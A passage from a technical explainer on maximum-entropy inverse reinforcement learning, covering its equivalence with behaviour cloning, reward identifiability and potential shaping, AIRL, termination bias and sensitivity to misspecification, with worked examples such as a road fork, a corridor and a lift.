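plus terms for the dynamics that do not depend on θ. This is −g(θ), so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising g.

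For the driver, the log likelihood of all 100 trips is

73θ − 100 ln(1 + e^θ)

The likelihood is highest at θ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.995. The method has recovered a reward gap of about 1 between the two roads, which matches the earlier example, where rewards of 1 and 0 produced the 73/27 split. With only 100 trips, the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.55 to 1.44. The trips also determine only the gap, not the two individual rewards.

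The calculation also rules out the zero reward, which explains any behaviour perfectly under strict optimality. With a reward of zero, a soft-optimal driver at the fork would choose each route with equal probability. The average log loss of that prediction is 0.110 higher per trip than the fitted reward's. Over 100 trips, the recorded choices are therefore about 59,000 times more probable under the fitted reward than under the zero reward.

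Gleave and Toyer note that with a discount factor below 1, the quantity being maximised is not quite a likelihood, because later actions count for less. They also note that if the dynamics are random, the values cancel exactly only when outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics predict. This is a reasonable approximation for a large set of demonstrations.

A practical advantage of the likelihood view is that the reward no longer has to be linear. It can be a neural network with parameters θ. The gradient is then the difference between the reward's average gradient with respect to θ over the demonstrations and its average over the learner's own behaviour. The guarantees from feature matching no longer apply, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

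### Why the entropy must be causal

The 2008 version of the method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. If the dynamics are deterministic, this gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The causal-entropy method gives the same result in this case because the actions are the only source of randomness.

When outcomes are random, the entropy of a trajectory has two parts:

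trajectory entropy = causal entropy + entropy of the outcomes

The exact 2008 model was intractable when actions had random outcomes, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponential of the return by the probability of the outcomes along the path. They assumed that this randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer use a small example called RiskyPath, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, to show what happens when that assumption fails. An agent can take a sure two-step route to the goal, or a one-step gamble that leads to the goal or a disaster with equal probability. The goal has a reward of 1 and the disaster −100. If the agent receives the reward on arrival, the sure route has a return of γ, because the agent reaches the goal one step later than in a successful gamble. The gamble has an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5.

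The 2008 approximation compares these weights:

sure route: exp(γ)

gamble: 0.5 × exp(1) + 0.5 × exp(−100) ≈ 1.36

The gamble has the larger weight whenever γ is below 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. At γ = 0.2, its probability is 53 per cent. Even at γ = 0.9, where the sure route is more likely, the gamble has a probability of 36 per cent. Larger prizes make the problem worse. If the goal were worth 10, the gamble would have the larger weight for any discount factor below 0.93.

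As in the inference reading of control, the model mistakenly treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of only ln 2. Raising the disaster's penalty from 100 to a million would barely change the probabilities, because exp(−100) is already close to zero. Anyone fitting this model to a cautious demonstrator would have to attribute the caution to something else, such as a liking for the stop on the way to the goal.

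Under causal entropy, the gamble's Q is the ordinary average, −49.5, and the probability of choosing it is less than one in 10²¹ for any discount factor. Ziebart and colleagues also note that the worst-case guarantee on log loss holds for causal entropy but not for the earlier approach when outcomes are random.

They tested the causal method on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics. The demonstrations were five runs of 100 steps, made by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. A margin-based method performed poorly because no cost function made such imperfect flying optimal. The causal method matched the demonstrator's average performance by design, and the optimal controller for its inferred cost was often better than the demonstrator under the original cost. The noise model could separate the demonstrator's aim from the errors. However, the test favoured the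 causal method because the original cost was quadratic and the features could represent it exactly.

### Learning from taxi drivers

The 2008 method was designed for roads, where a turn reliably leads to the expected street, so trajectory entropy is safe to use. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 transitions between them. They described each route with 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They discarded about 30 per cent of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

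Each method had to predict the whole route from its start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin-based | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The substantial lead over the fastest-route method comes mostly from learning the drivers' preferences, whichever method is used to learn them. Using maximum entropy instead of the turn-by-turn model added only one or two percentage points to these scores.

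The turn-by-turn model makes a turn exponentially more likely the better the best route beyond it, regardless of how many good routes there are. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn model gives that road a probability of 50 per cent, so the routes get 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because the soft value of the shared road includes both ways to continue. The difference affects predicted probabilities more than the single best guess. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the turn-by-turn model, so a typical route was about 2.9 times more probable under maximum entropy.

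*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses the same drivers' data with richer features, including the time of day and live traffic reports. It reports 82.6 per cent shared distance, with 61 per cent of routes at least 90 per cent correct. Its model also trained on 80 per cent of the routes instead of 20 per cent, so the richer features may not explain all of the improvement.

The paper also compares an inferred reward with something close to behaviour cloning. Its Markov models predict the next turn from what drivers did at the same intersection before. The best one was right 86.2 per cent of the time over 55,725 decisions, against 93.2 per cent for the maximum-entropy model. A Markov model that ignored the destination was 85.8 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent when the model sorted destinations into four million map squares, because it then had few or no past trips to copy. The maximum-entropy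 model could use the exact destination, since the cost it learned for a type of road or turn applies to every trip.

### When the dynamics are unknown

The algorithm needs the dynamics both to find the soft-optimal policy and to compute its feature counts. A road map supplies them, but few robots have an equivalent. Without known dynamics, a learner could train a policy by entropy-regularised reinforcement learning after every change to the reward, but this would take a great deal of computation.

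Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, avoids most of that expense with importance sampling. The learner draws trajectories from some convenient distribution q, then gives each trajectory τ a weight

w(τ) = exp(return of τ) / q(τ)

A trajectory gets more weight if q produces it too rarely for the current reward, and less if q produces it too often. Suppose the current reward at the fork is 1 for north and 0 for south, and q chooses each with equal probability. Each northbound sample then has a weight of e/0.5 = 5.44, and each southbound sample has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. North's share of the total weight is 5.44/7.44, or 73 per cent, which estimates the soft-optimal policy's feature count without computing that policy.

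In a long task, a poor q would rarely produce a good trajectory, and the few good samples would dominate the estimate. Guided cost learning therefore trains q for a few steps of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning after each update to the reward, which moves q towards the soft-optimal policy. q need not reach that policy, because the weights correct for the remaining difference.

The method has scaled to simulated continuous control, although Gleave and Toyer say it needed several additions to work in practice. For example, the sampling distribution also included an approximation of the demonstrator's trajectories, and the reward network had a structure suited to reaching goals. Adversarial methods, which train a classifier to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, later removed the need for importance sampling.

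Tests can overstate how well these methods work if an episode ends when the robot falls over. Many implementations implicitly set the reward after the end of an episode to zero, so the robot learns to stay upright from any reward that is always positive. In a simulated hopping task, a constant positive reward was enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length, where the robot can't learn anything from a constant reward.

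Guided cost learning also uses the 2008 model of whole trajectories. Its weights contain the exponential of each trajectory's return, so its theory holds only for deterministic dynamics. In a task like RiskyPath, it would lead to the same error about the gamble.

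## When do behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning give the same policy?

Behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. Cloning searches over policies directly, while inverse reinforcement learning searches over rewards, each of which determines a soft-optimal policy. If both use the same likelihood, they can give different policies only when one search includes a policy that the other leaves out.

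At the fork, both methods give the 73/27 policy. They also agree on much longer tasks if the reward can be any function of state and action.

### Every policy is soft-optimal for some reward

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and define the reward

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s)

The policy π is soft-optimal for this reward. To check, guess that the soft value V is zero in every state and put the guess into the soft Bellman equations:

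Q(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + γ · 0 = α ln π(a | s)

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(ln π(a | s)) = α ln 1 = 0

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α) = π(a | s)

The second line confirms the guess, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The third line is the formula for the soft-optimal policy, and it gives the policy we started with. With a discount below 1, the equations have only one solution, so this is the only soft-optimal policy for this reward. In a task with a fixed number of steps, we can do the same check backwards from the last step.

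For the driver at temperature 1, the reward is −0.315 for north and −1.309 for south. The 73/27 policy averages −0.583 in reward and gains 0.583 in entropy, for a total of zero. A 50/50 policy totals −0.119, and always going north totals −0.315. These shortfalls equal the reverse KL divergences listed in the first table of policies. Under a log-policy reward, any policy's total is −α times its reverse KL divergence from π, summed over the steps it takes, so the total is highest when the policy copies π.

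If the reward is unrestricted, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can represent every policy that gives all actions nonzero probability, so it has the same maximum-likelihood policy as behaviour cloning. The only exception is when that policy gives an action zero probability, which behaviour cloning can learn exactly but inverse reinforcement learning can only approach.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that, without a restriction on the reward, behaviour cloning already solves the inverse problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result to restricted sets of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. If the log probabilities are bounded, cloning within such a set is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards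 α ln π, where π is any policy in the set. The same argument applies to language models, whose actions are tokens.

This also means that a good fit is no evidence that the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. A person who chose roads by rolling dice, or out of habit, would be soft-optimal for a reward equal to the log of their own policy. Recorded behaviour could contradict the model only if we restrict which rewards are allowed.

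### The general inversion

The log-policy reward is one of many that produce the same policy. To find the others, take logs of the soft-optimal policy, which gives Q(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s), and substitute the first soft Bellman equation for Q. The result is

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any function V of the state, this reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and V as its soft value. The check is the same as before, except that the log-sum-exp equals V(s) instead of zero.

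At the fork, the trip ends after one choice, so the last term disappears. Setting V to 1.31 changes the rewards from −0.315 and −1.309 to about 1 and 0, the values in the earlier example. In general, a task with n states and k actions has n × k rewards. The policy fixes k − 1 independent numbers in each state, so n numbers remain free, one for the value of V in each state.

Setting V to zero everywhere amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator, who chooses actions only by their immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse methods make this assumption without stating it. The assumption does no harm if the aim is to reproduce the policy in the same environment. Some algorithms use it. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, turn a cloned policy into a reward for further training, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized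 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the log of a cloned policy as its first estimate of the reward.

### A corridor with two unseen cells

The two methods stop giving the same policy when the reward has fewer free parameters than the policy. For example, suppose a demonstrator moves along a corridor of five cells and a run ends at cell 5. In every other cell, the demonstrator can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 leaves the demonstrator in place. Every step has the same unknown penalty, there is no discounting, and the temperature is 1.

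The recordings consist of 100 separate decisions at cell 3 and 100 at cell 4. In each cell, the demonstrator went right 98 times. A clone that stores a separate table entry for each cell learns the 98/2 split in both. It has no data for cells 1 and 2, so any probabilities there give the same log loss.

Inverse reinforcement learning has only the cost to fit, and the best value is about 2. Working out the soft values for that cost gives a policy for the whole corridor:

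| Cell | Soft value | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −5.94 | 0.98 |
| 3 | −3.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −1.98 | 0.98 |

A step left from cell 3 wastes two steps, one out and one back, and loses 4 units of reward. At cell 1 the wall blocks the step left, so it wastes only one step and loses 2 units. The model therefore predicts a lower probability of going right at cell 1. That probability is exactly 1 − exp(−c), where c is the reward lost per wasted step.

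The data include no decisions near the wall, so the prediction there combines a cost learned elsewhere with the layout of the corridor. The prediction is uncertain because four left steps in 200 decisions don't give a very precise estimate of the cost. A 95 per cent interval for the share of left steps corresponds to a range of about 0.78 to 0.91 in the prediction for cell 1.

The inversion formula shows how the two methods describe the same behaviour at cell 3. With a cost of exactly 2, the fitted policy goes left there with probability 0.0187, close to the clone's 0.02. The log-policy reward for the fitted policy is −0.02 for going right and −3.98 for going left. Adding the soft value of cell 3 and subtracting that of the next cell gives

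right: −0.02 − 3.96 + 1.98 = −2.00

left: −3.98 − 3.96 + 5.94 = −2.00

Inverse reinforcement learning can extend the behaviour to cells 1 and 2 only because we required the cost to be the same everywhere. If the reward for each action in each cell were a free parameter, inverse reinforcement learning would be as uninformative about these two cells as the table, because every possible policy there would have a log-policy reward with the same likelihood.

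A neural network clone would generalise to cells 1 and 2, but in a way that depends on its design and inputs, not on the corridor. For example, a network that ignored the cell number would predict 98 per cent everywhere, which agrees with the fitted-cost model at cell 2 but misses the effect of the wall at cell 1.

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) makes the same case for inferring a reward. Direct imitation has little to copy in states that demonstrators avoid, but the inferred reward and a model of the dynamics can be used to choose actions there. The Pittsburgh taxi study is a large-scale version of the corridor example, with costs for types of road instead of a single cost per step.

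### Few samples and random outcomes

Gleave and Toyer note that feature matching and maximum likelihood are the same problem only if outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the environment's dynamics predict. When the dynamics are random and there are few demonstrations, these frequencies usually don't match, so the two objectives differ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the difference exactly. For a recording from a fixed start, without discounting,

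α × log loss = V(start) − return + luck

where the log loss is added up over the steps and

luck = Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]]

Feature matching minimises the average of the first two terms on the right, and maximum likelihood minimises the average of all three. The luck term measures how much better each outcome was than the average outcome of the same action. It is zero if the dynamics are deterministic, and its average is zero with unlimited data. With stochastic dynamics and finite data, its average depends on the reward through V and can change which reward fits best.

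An example adapted from theirs shows how much the two objectives can differ. A traveller going to an island can take a bridge, which always leads to the east town, or a ferry, which lands at the east or west town with equal probability. Each town has a café where the traveller may stop. The rewards for the two cafés are unknown, and everything else has a reward of zero. We have one recording, in which the traveller took the ferry, landed at the east town and stopped at the café.

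The two methods move the west café's reward in opposite directions. Feature matching keeps lowering it, because the learner's policy sometimes visits the café and the recording contains no visits. Maximum likelihood raises it, because the traveller chose a ferry that might have gone west, and that choice is more likely if the west café has a high reward. With many recordings, about half of the ferries would land in the west, and what the travellers did there would show whether they valued the café.

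Luck also makes the likelihood harder to maximise. The table gives the log loss of the single recording for three pairs of café rewards at temperature 1.

| West café | East café | Feature-matching loss | Luck | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, but its log loss is higher than either of theirs. An algorithm that adjusts the rewards step by step to lower the log loss could therefore get stuck before reaching the lowest value. The feature-matching loss doesn't have this problem because it is convex.

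However, feature matching may need more recordings when outcomes are random, because it compares total feature counts, which vary between runs partly by chance. The likelihood measures only how well the policy predicts the actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could reach the best possible accuracy, but they leave open whether any practical algorithm can, even in small tasks.

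With the log-policy reward, V is zero in every state, so the luck term is also zero. Behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore still give the same policy on any set of recordings, whether or not the dynamics are random.

### When a restricted reward helps and when it hurts

Restricting the reward class helps most when the class is much simpler than the policy and still includes a reward that explains the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with d reward features and n demonstrations, the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's runs and the learner's shrinks in proportion to d/n, assuming deterministic dynamics and a demonstrator who is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. Foster and colleagues prove the same rate for cloning under a different measure of distance, with d counting policy features instead. So neither method generally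 needs fewer demonstrations, and the better choice is the one that can describe the behaviour correctly with fewer features. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires computation for planning, which these rates don't include.

In practice, inverse methods have often learned good policies from very few demonstrations in settings where cloning fails. Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) try to explain this in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning*. A well-chosen reward class may be one reason, but it can't be the only one, because many of these methods use flexible neural network rewards and also train by interacting with the environment.

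Inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong reward class can do worse than cloning even where there is plenty of data. Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a window the demonstrator enjoys, so that each step taken from that cell has a reward of 0.74 and every other step has a reward of −1.97. The demonstrator still goes right 98 per cent of the time at cell 3, but only 70 per cent at cell 4. If we again fit a single reward for all steps, using equal numbers of decisions from the two cells, the best value is about −1.03.

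| Probability of going right | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Single fitted cost | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Table-based clone | no data | no data | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The single cost is a compromise between the two cells, so the predictions for both are wrong, and more recordings would not help. The predictions for cells 1 and 2 are also wrong, although the demonstrator's behaviour there is unchanged to the nearest percentage point. Adding a separate reward for cell 4 would fix all four predictions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that learning a reward directly depends on choosing an adequate and complete set of features. Neu and Szepesvári think it unrealistic to expect precise knowledge of the features, and say that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs even the features' scales to be right.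 Their own method still tunes a reward, but the measure of success is how closely the policy matches the demonstrator's. In two artificial tasks, they found it more reliable and efficient than some earlier methods.

How much a wrong class matters also depends on how we judge the learner. If we had recorded whole runs, the policy for the fitted cost would take the same number of steps on average as the demonstrator, because that is the feature the fit has to match. That is enough if we care only about the length of the trip. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this result for feature matching, without assuming the demonstrator is soft-optimal. If the reward we judge by belongs to the class, the learner's shortfall comes from sampling error in the recorded returns and from the entropy bonus, whose contribution shrinks with the temperature. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards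 outside the class, such as one for the view from the window.

Comparing the restricted model with a clone can expose some errors. In the window example, the single-cost model has an average log loss of 0.44 per decision, against 0.35 for the table, a clear sign that the reward class is too narrow. But the comparison only works where there are recordings. Suppose there is no window, and each step costs 1 at cell 1 and 2 everywhere else. The demonstrator would then go right at cell 1 63 per cent of the time, not 86. At cells 3 and 4, the probabilities would change by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to notice in 200 decisions.

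## How much of the demonstrator's reward can be recovered?

Even unlimited demonstrations leave V in the inversion formula free, and different choices of V can describe demonstrators with opposite tastes.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a lift serves two floors. At each step, a passenger presses "up" or "down" and spends the next step on that floor. The temperature is 1 and the discount is 0.9. Each step that starts upstairs has a reward of d, and pressing "up" has a separate reward of b, perhaps because the passenger enjoys the button. Both floors offer the same choices, so the soft value of being upstairs is higher by exactly d. If p is the probability of pressing "up", the soft-optimal policy satisfies

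ln[p/(1 − p)] = b + 0.9d

The left-hand side is the log odds. A passenger who presses "up" 71 per cent of the time has log odds of 0.9, so every pair of rewards with b + 0.9d = 0.9 fits this behaviour exactly. The table gives three such pairs. Its last two columns show what would happen if the passenger's discount were 0.5, or if an electrician swapped the buttons' wires and the passenger knew it.

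| Reward upstairs (d) | Reward for pressing "up" (b) | Presses "up" | Presses "up" with discount 0.5 | Goes upstairs after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 71% | 71% | 29% |
| −1 | 1.8 | 71% | 79% | 6% |

The first passenger likes being upstairs. The third dislikes being upstairs, but enjoys pressing the button enough to outweigh that. An observer could not tell them apart from their behaviour in the original lift.

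Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change to a reward in 1999 and called it potential shaping. It gives each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potentials cancel just as the soft values do in the likelihood calculation, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). In the lift example, a potential of 1 upstairs and 0 downstairs turns the first reward in the table into the second. If two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy, the potential that relates them is the difference between their V functions.

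Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. Cao and colleagues proved a converse for soft-optimal demonstrators: if the dynamics, discount and temperature are known, any two rewards of state and action that give the same policy differ only by shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to econometrics work from 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions, and add that the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes.

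### A second discount or a different environment

The table shows that the ambiguity matters once the discount or the wiring changes, but the same changes can also reveal the true reward. Suppose a second passenger has the same reward but a discount of 0.5, and presses "up" 62 per cent of the time, for log odds of 0.5. There are now two equations:

b + 0.9d = 0.9

b + 0.5d = 0.5

The only solution is d = 1 and b = 0. Cao and colleagues proved the general version, in which two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward but have different discounts or dynamics. Their policies determine the reward up to an added constant if their problems are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no non-constant change to one demonstrator's V has exactly the same effect on the reward as a non-constant change to the other's.

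The condition fails, for example, when a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. The colour of its square then alternates whatever it does, so a bonus for white squares never affects its behaviour, and observing the robot under a second discount factor cannot reveal it. The problem disappears if the robot can also stay where it is.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Using only the exact policy for a discount of 0.95, they found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

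In practice, the policies are estimated, so the two discounts also need to be far apart. In the lift, d is the difference in log odds divided by the difference in discounts. An error of 0.05 in the difference in log odds changes d by 0.08 if the discounts are 0.9 and 0.25, but by 1 if they are 0.9 and 0.85.

A known deadline can replace the second demonstrator. On the last press before the lift closes, the choice affects no later reward, so the log odds are b. On the press before that, they are b + 0.9d. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the reward is the same at every step and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

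A learner may also not need to recover the full reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when they don't identify the reward completely.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the lift, this sets b to zero and leaves d = 1. It works because shaping usually adds a term that depends on the action through the next state. A state-only reward rules out such shaping unless all the states reachable in one step have the same potential.

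Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a theorem about transfer. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and a learner finds a state-only reward that gives the same soft-optimal policy. If the dynamics are "decomposable", the two rewards also give the same soft-optimal policy under any other dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. The chessboard also fails this condition, because each square leads only to squares of the other colour.

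Cao and colleagues found the original statement of the condition imprecise about actions. In their version, decomposability is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, but if outcomes are random, each state also needs as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. It is unclear how often real tasks meet the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks or Atari games meet it, although Fu and colleagues say all their test environments do.

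Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds its classifier around the expression

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the shaping, and g is the reward that the learner takes to a new environment. In a random problem with 16 states, this method recovered the true reward. A version whose g could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward did little better than a random one once the dynamics changed.

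They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

The ant with the AIRL reward learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, while the copied policy did not move forward. But AIRL's score, averaged over five runs, was only about 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal.

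Restricting the reward to depend only on states can also reduce performance. On a simulated running task with no change in dynamics, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840. A state-only reward cannot represent a preference about actions, such as preferring those that take less effort.

Behaviour sometimes shows that the assumption is wrong. A state-only reward in the lift implies the same probability of pressing "up" on both floors, so a passenger who pressed it 71 per cent of the time downstairs and 90 per cent upstairs would contradict it. But the button-lover in the table's second row also presses "up" with the same probability on both floors. AIRL would infer that this passenger likes the upper floor, and would wrongly predict their behaviour after the rewiring.

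*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) does not assume that the reward depends only on the state. Its method learns the reward from a representation of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. The method earned higher returns than earlier adversarial methods on four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, but it has no comparable guarantee of recovering the correct reward.

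### When a constant matters

Most of these results recover the reward only up to an additive constant. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that this constant is harmless only if the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the corridor from the previous section, each step has a reward of −2 and the run ends at the last cell. Adding 3 to every step would raise that reward to 1, so the walker would have a reason never to end the run.

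Adversarial methods can make this mistake automatically. Their classifier outputs a probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator. Some methods use −ln(1 − D) as the reward, which is always positive, and others use ln D, which is always negative. If everything after the end of a run counts as zero, the sign of the reward affects when the learner ends the run, an effect called termination bias. A positive reward encourages the learner to keep going, which is why a constant reward was enough for the simulated hopping robot, and a negative reward encourages it to stop early.

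*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a pair of tasks that together expose the problem. In both tasks, a learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step is worth +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A method that always prolongs runs therefore does well on the first and badly on the second.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) fixes the bias by treating the end of a run as a state that lasts forever and learning a reward for it. Suppose every step gives a reward of 0.1 and the discount is 0.9. Continuing forever gives a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while finishing after one step gives only 0.1 if the final state has a value of zero. If the final state also gives 0.1 per step, finishing gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, so the constant reward no longer favours continuing.

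*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead recommends rewards that can be positive or negative, and reports that they can overcome both biases. AIRL uses such a reward, but Gleave and Toyer note that it never gives its classifier the final state, so it cannot learn the value of finishing.

### Separating goals from irrationality

The identification theorems above assume a soft-optimal demonstrator. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour.

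Any reward is then compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. For example, the lift passenger may like being upstairs and choose soft-optimally, or may dislike being upstairs and consistently favour worse options exactly as a soft-optimal passenger favours better ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every lift, whatever the wiring or discount, so the tests that separated the table's three passengers cannot tell these two apart.

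The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this fails too:

1. A planner and a reward together determine the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some useless pairs are almost that simple. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward.
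3. A realistic pair needs extra information about the person's biases. Irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, for instance, and a realistic planner would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the comparison depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the perverse passenger is a problem even without the third step, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code. Comparing the simplicity of the explanations therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

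Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about people's rewards or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these, because they judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Soft optimality is one such assumption, and it rules out the perverse passenger. But Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because it treats mistakes as random when many human mistakes are systematic. If someone repeatedly fails at something they could achieve, a soft-optimal model will tend to imply that they didn't want it.

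### How accurate must the model be?

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for exact opposites. If the assumed discount is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors in the assumed dynamics.

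In the lift example, suppose the passenger's discount is 0.90 but an analyst assumes 0.89. Rewards of d = −180 and b = 161.1 then fit the observed behaviour perfectly, because they give log odds of 161.1 − 0.89 × 180 = 0.9. With the correct discount, the same rewards give log odds of 161.1 − 0.90 × 180 = −0.9, so a learner trained on them would press "up" 29 per cent of the time instead of 71.

This error requires two enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the analyst had assumed a state-only reward, the estimate would have been d = 0.9/0.89 = 1.01, only 1 per cent too high. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show that a typical inference goes badly wrong.

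Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, because the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 1. A passenger who presses "up" 50.2 per cent of the time slightly prefers the upper floor, and one who presses it 49.8 per cent of the time slightly prefers the lower. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their state-only rewards are opposites. By contrast, an error in the temperature only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

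*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) suggests inferring demonstrators' discounts instead of fixing them arbitrarily. In its experiments with many demonstrators who shared a reward but had different discounts, only a small range of discounts was compatible with all their behaviour.

Researchers have also tried to make the demonstrator model more realistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models with human-like discounting and attitudes to risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the recovered reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Learning the model from data has proved difficult in practice.

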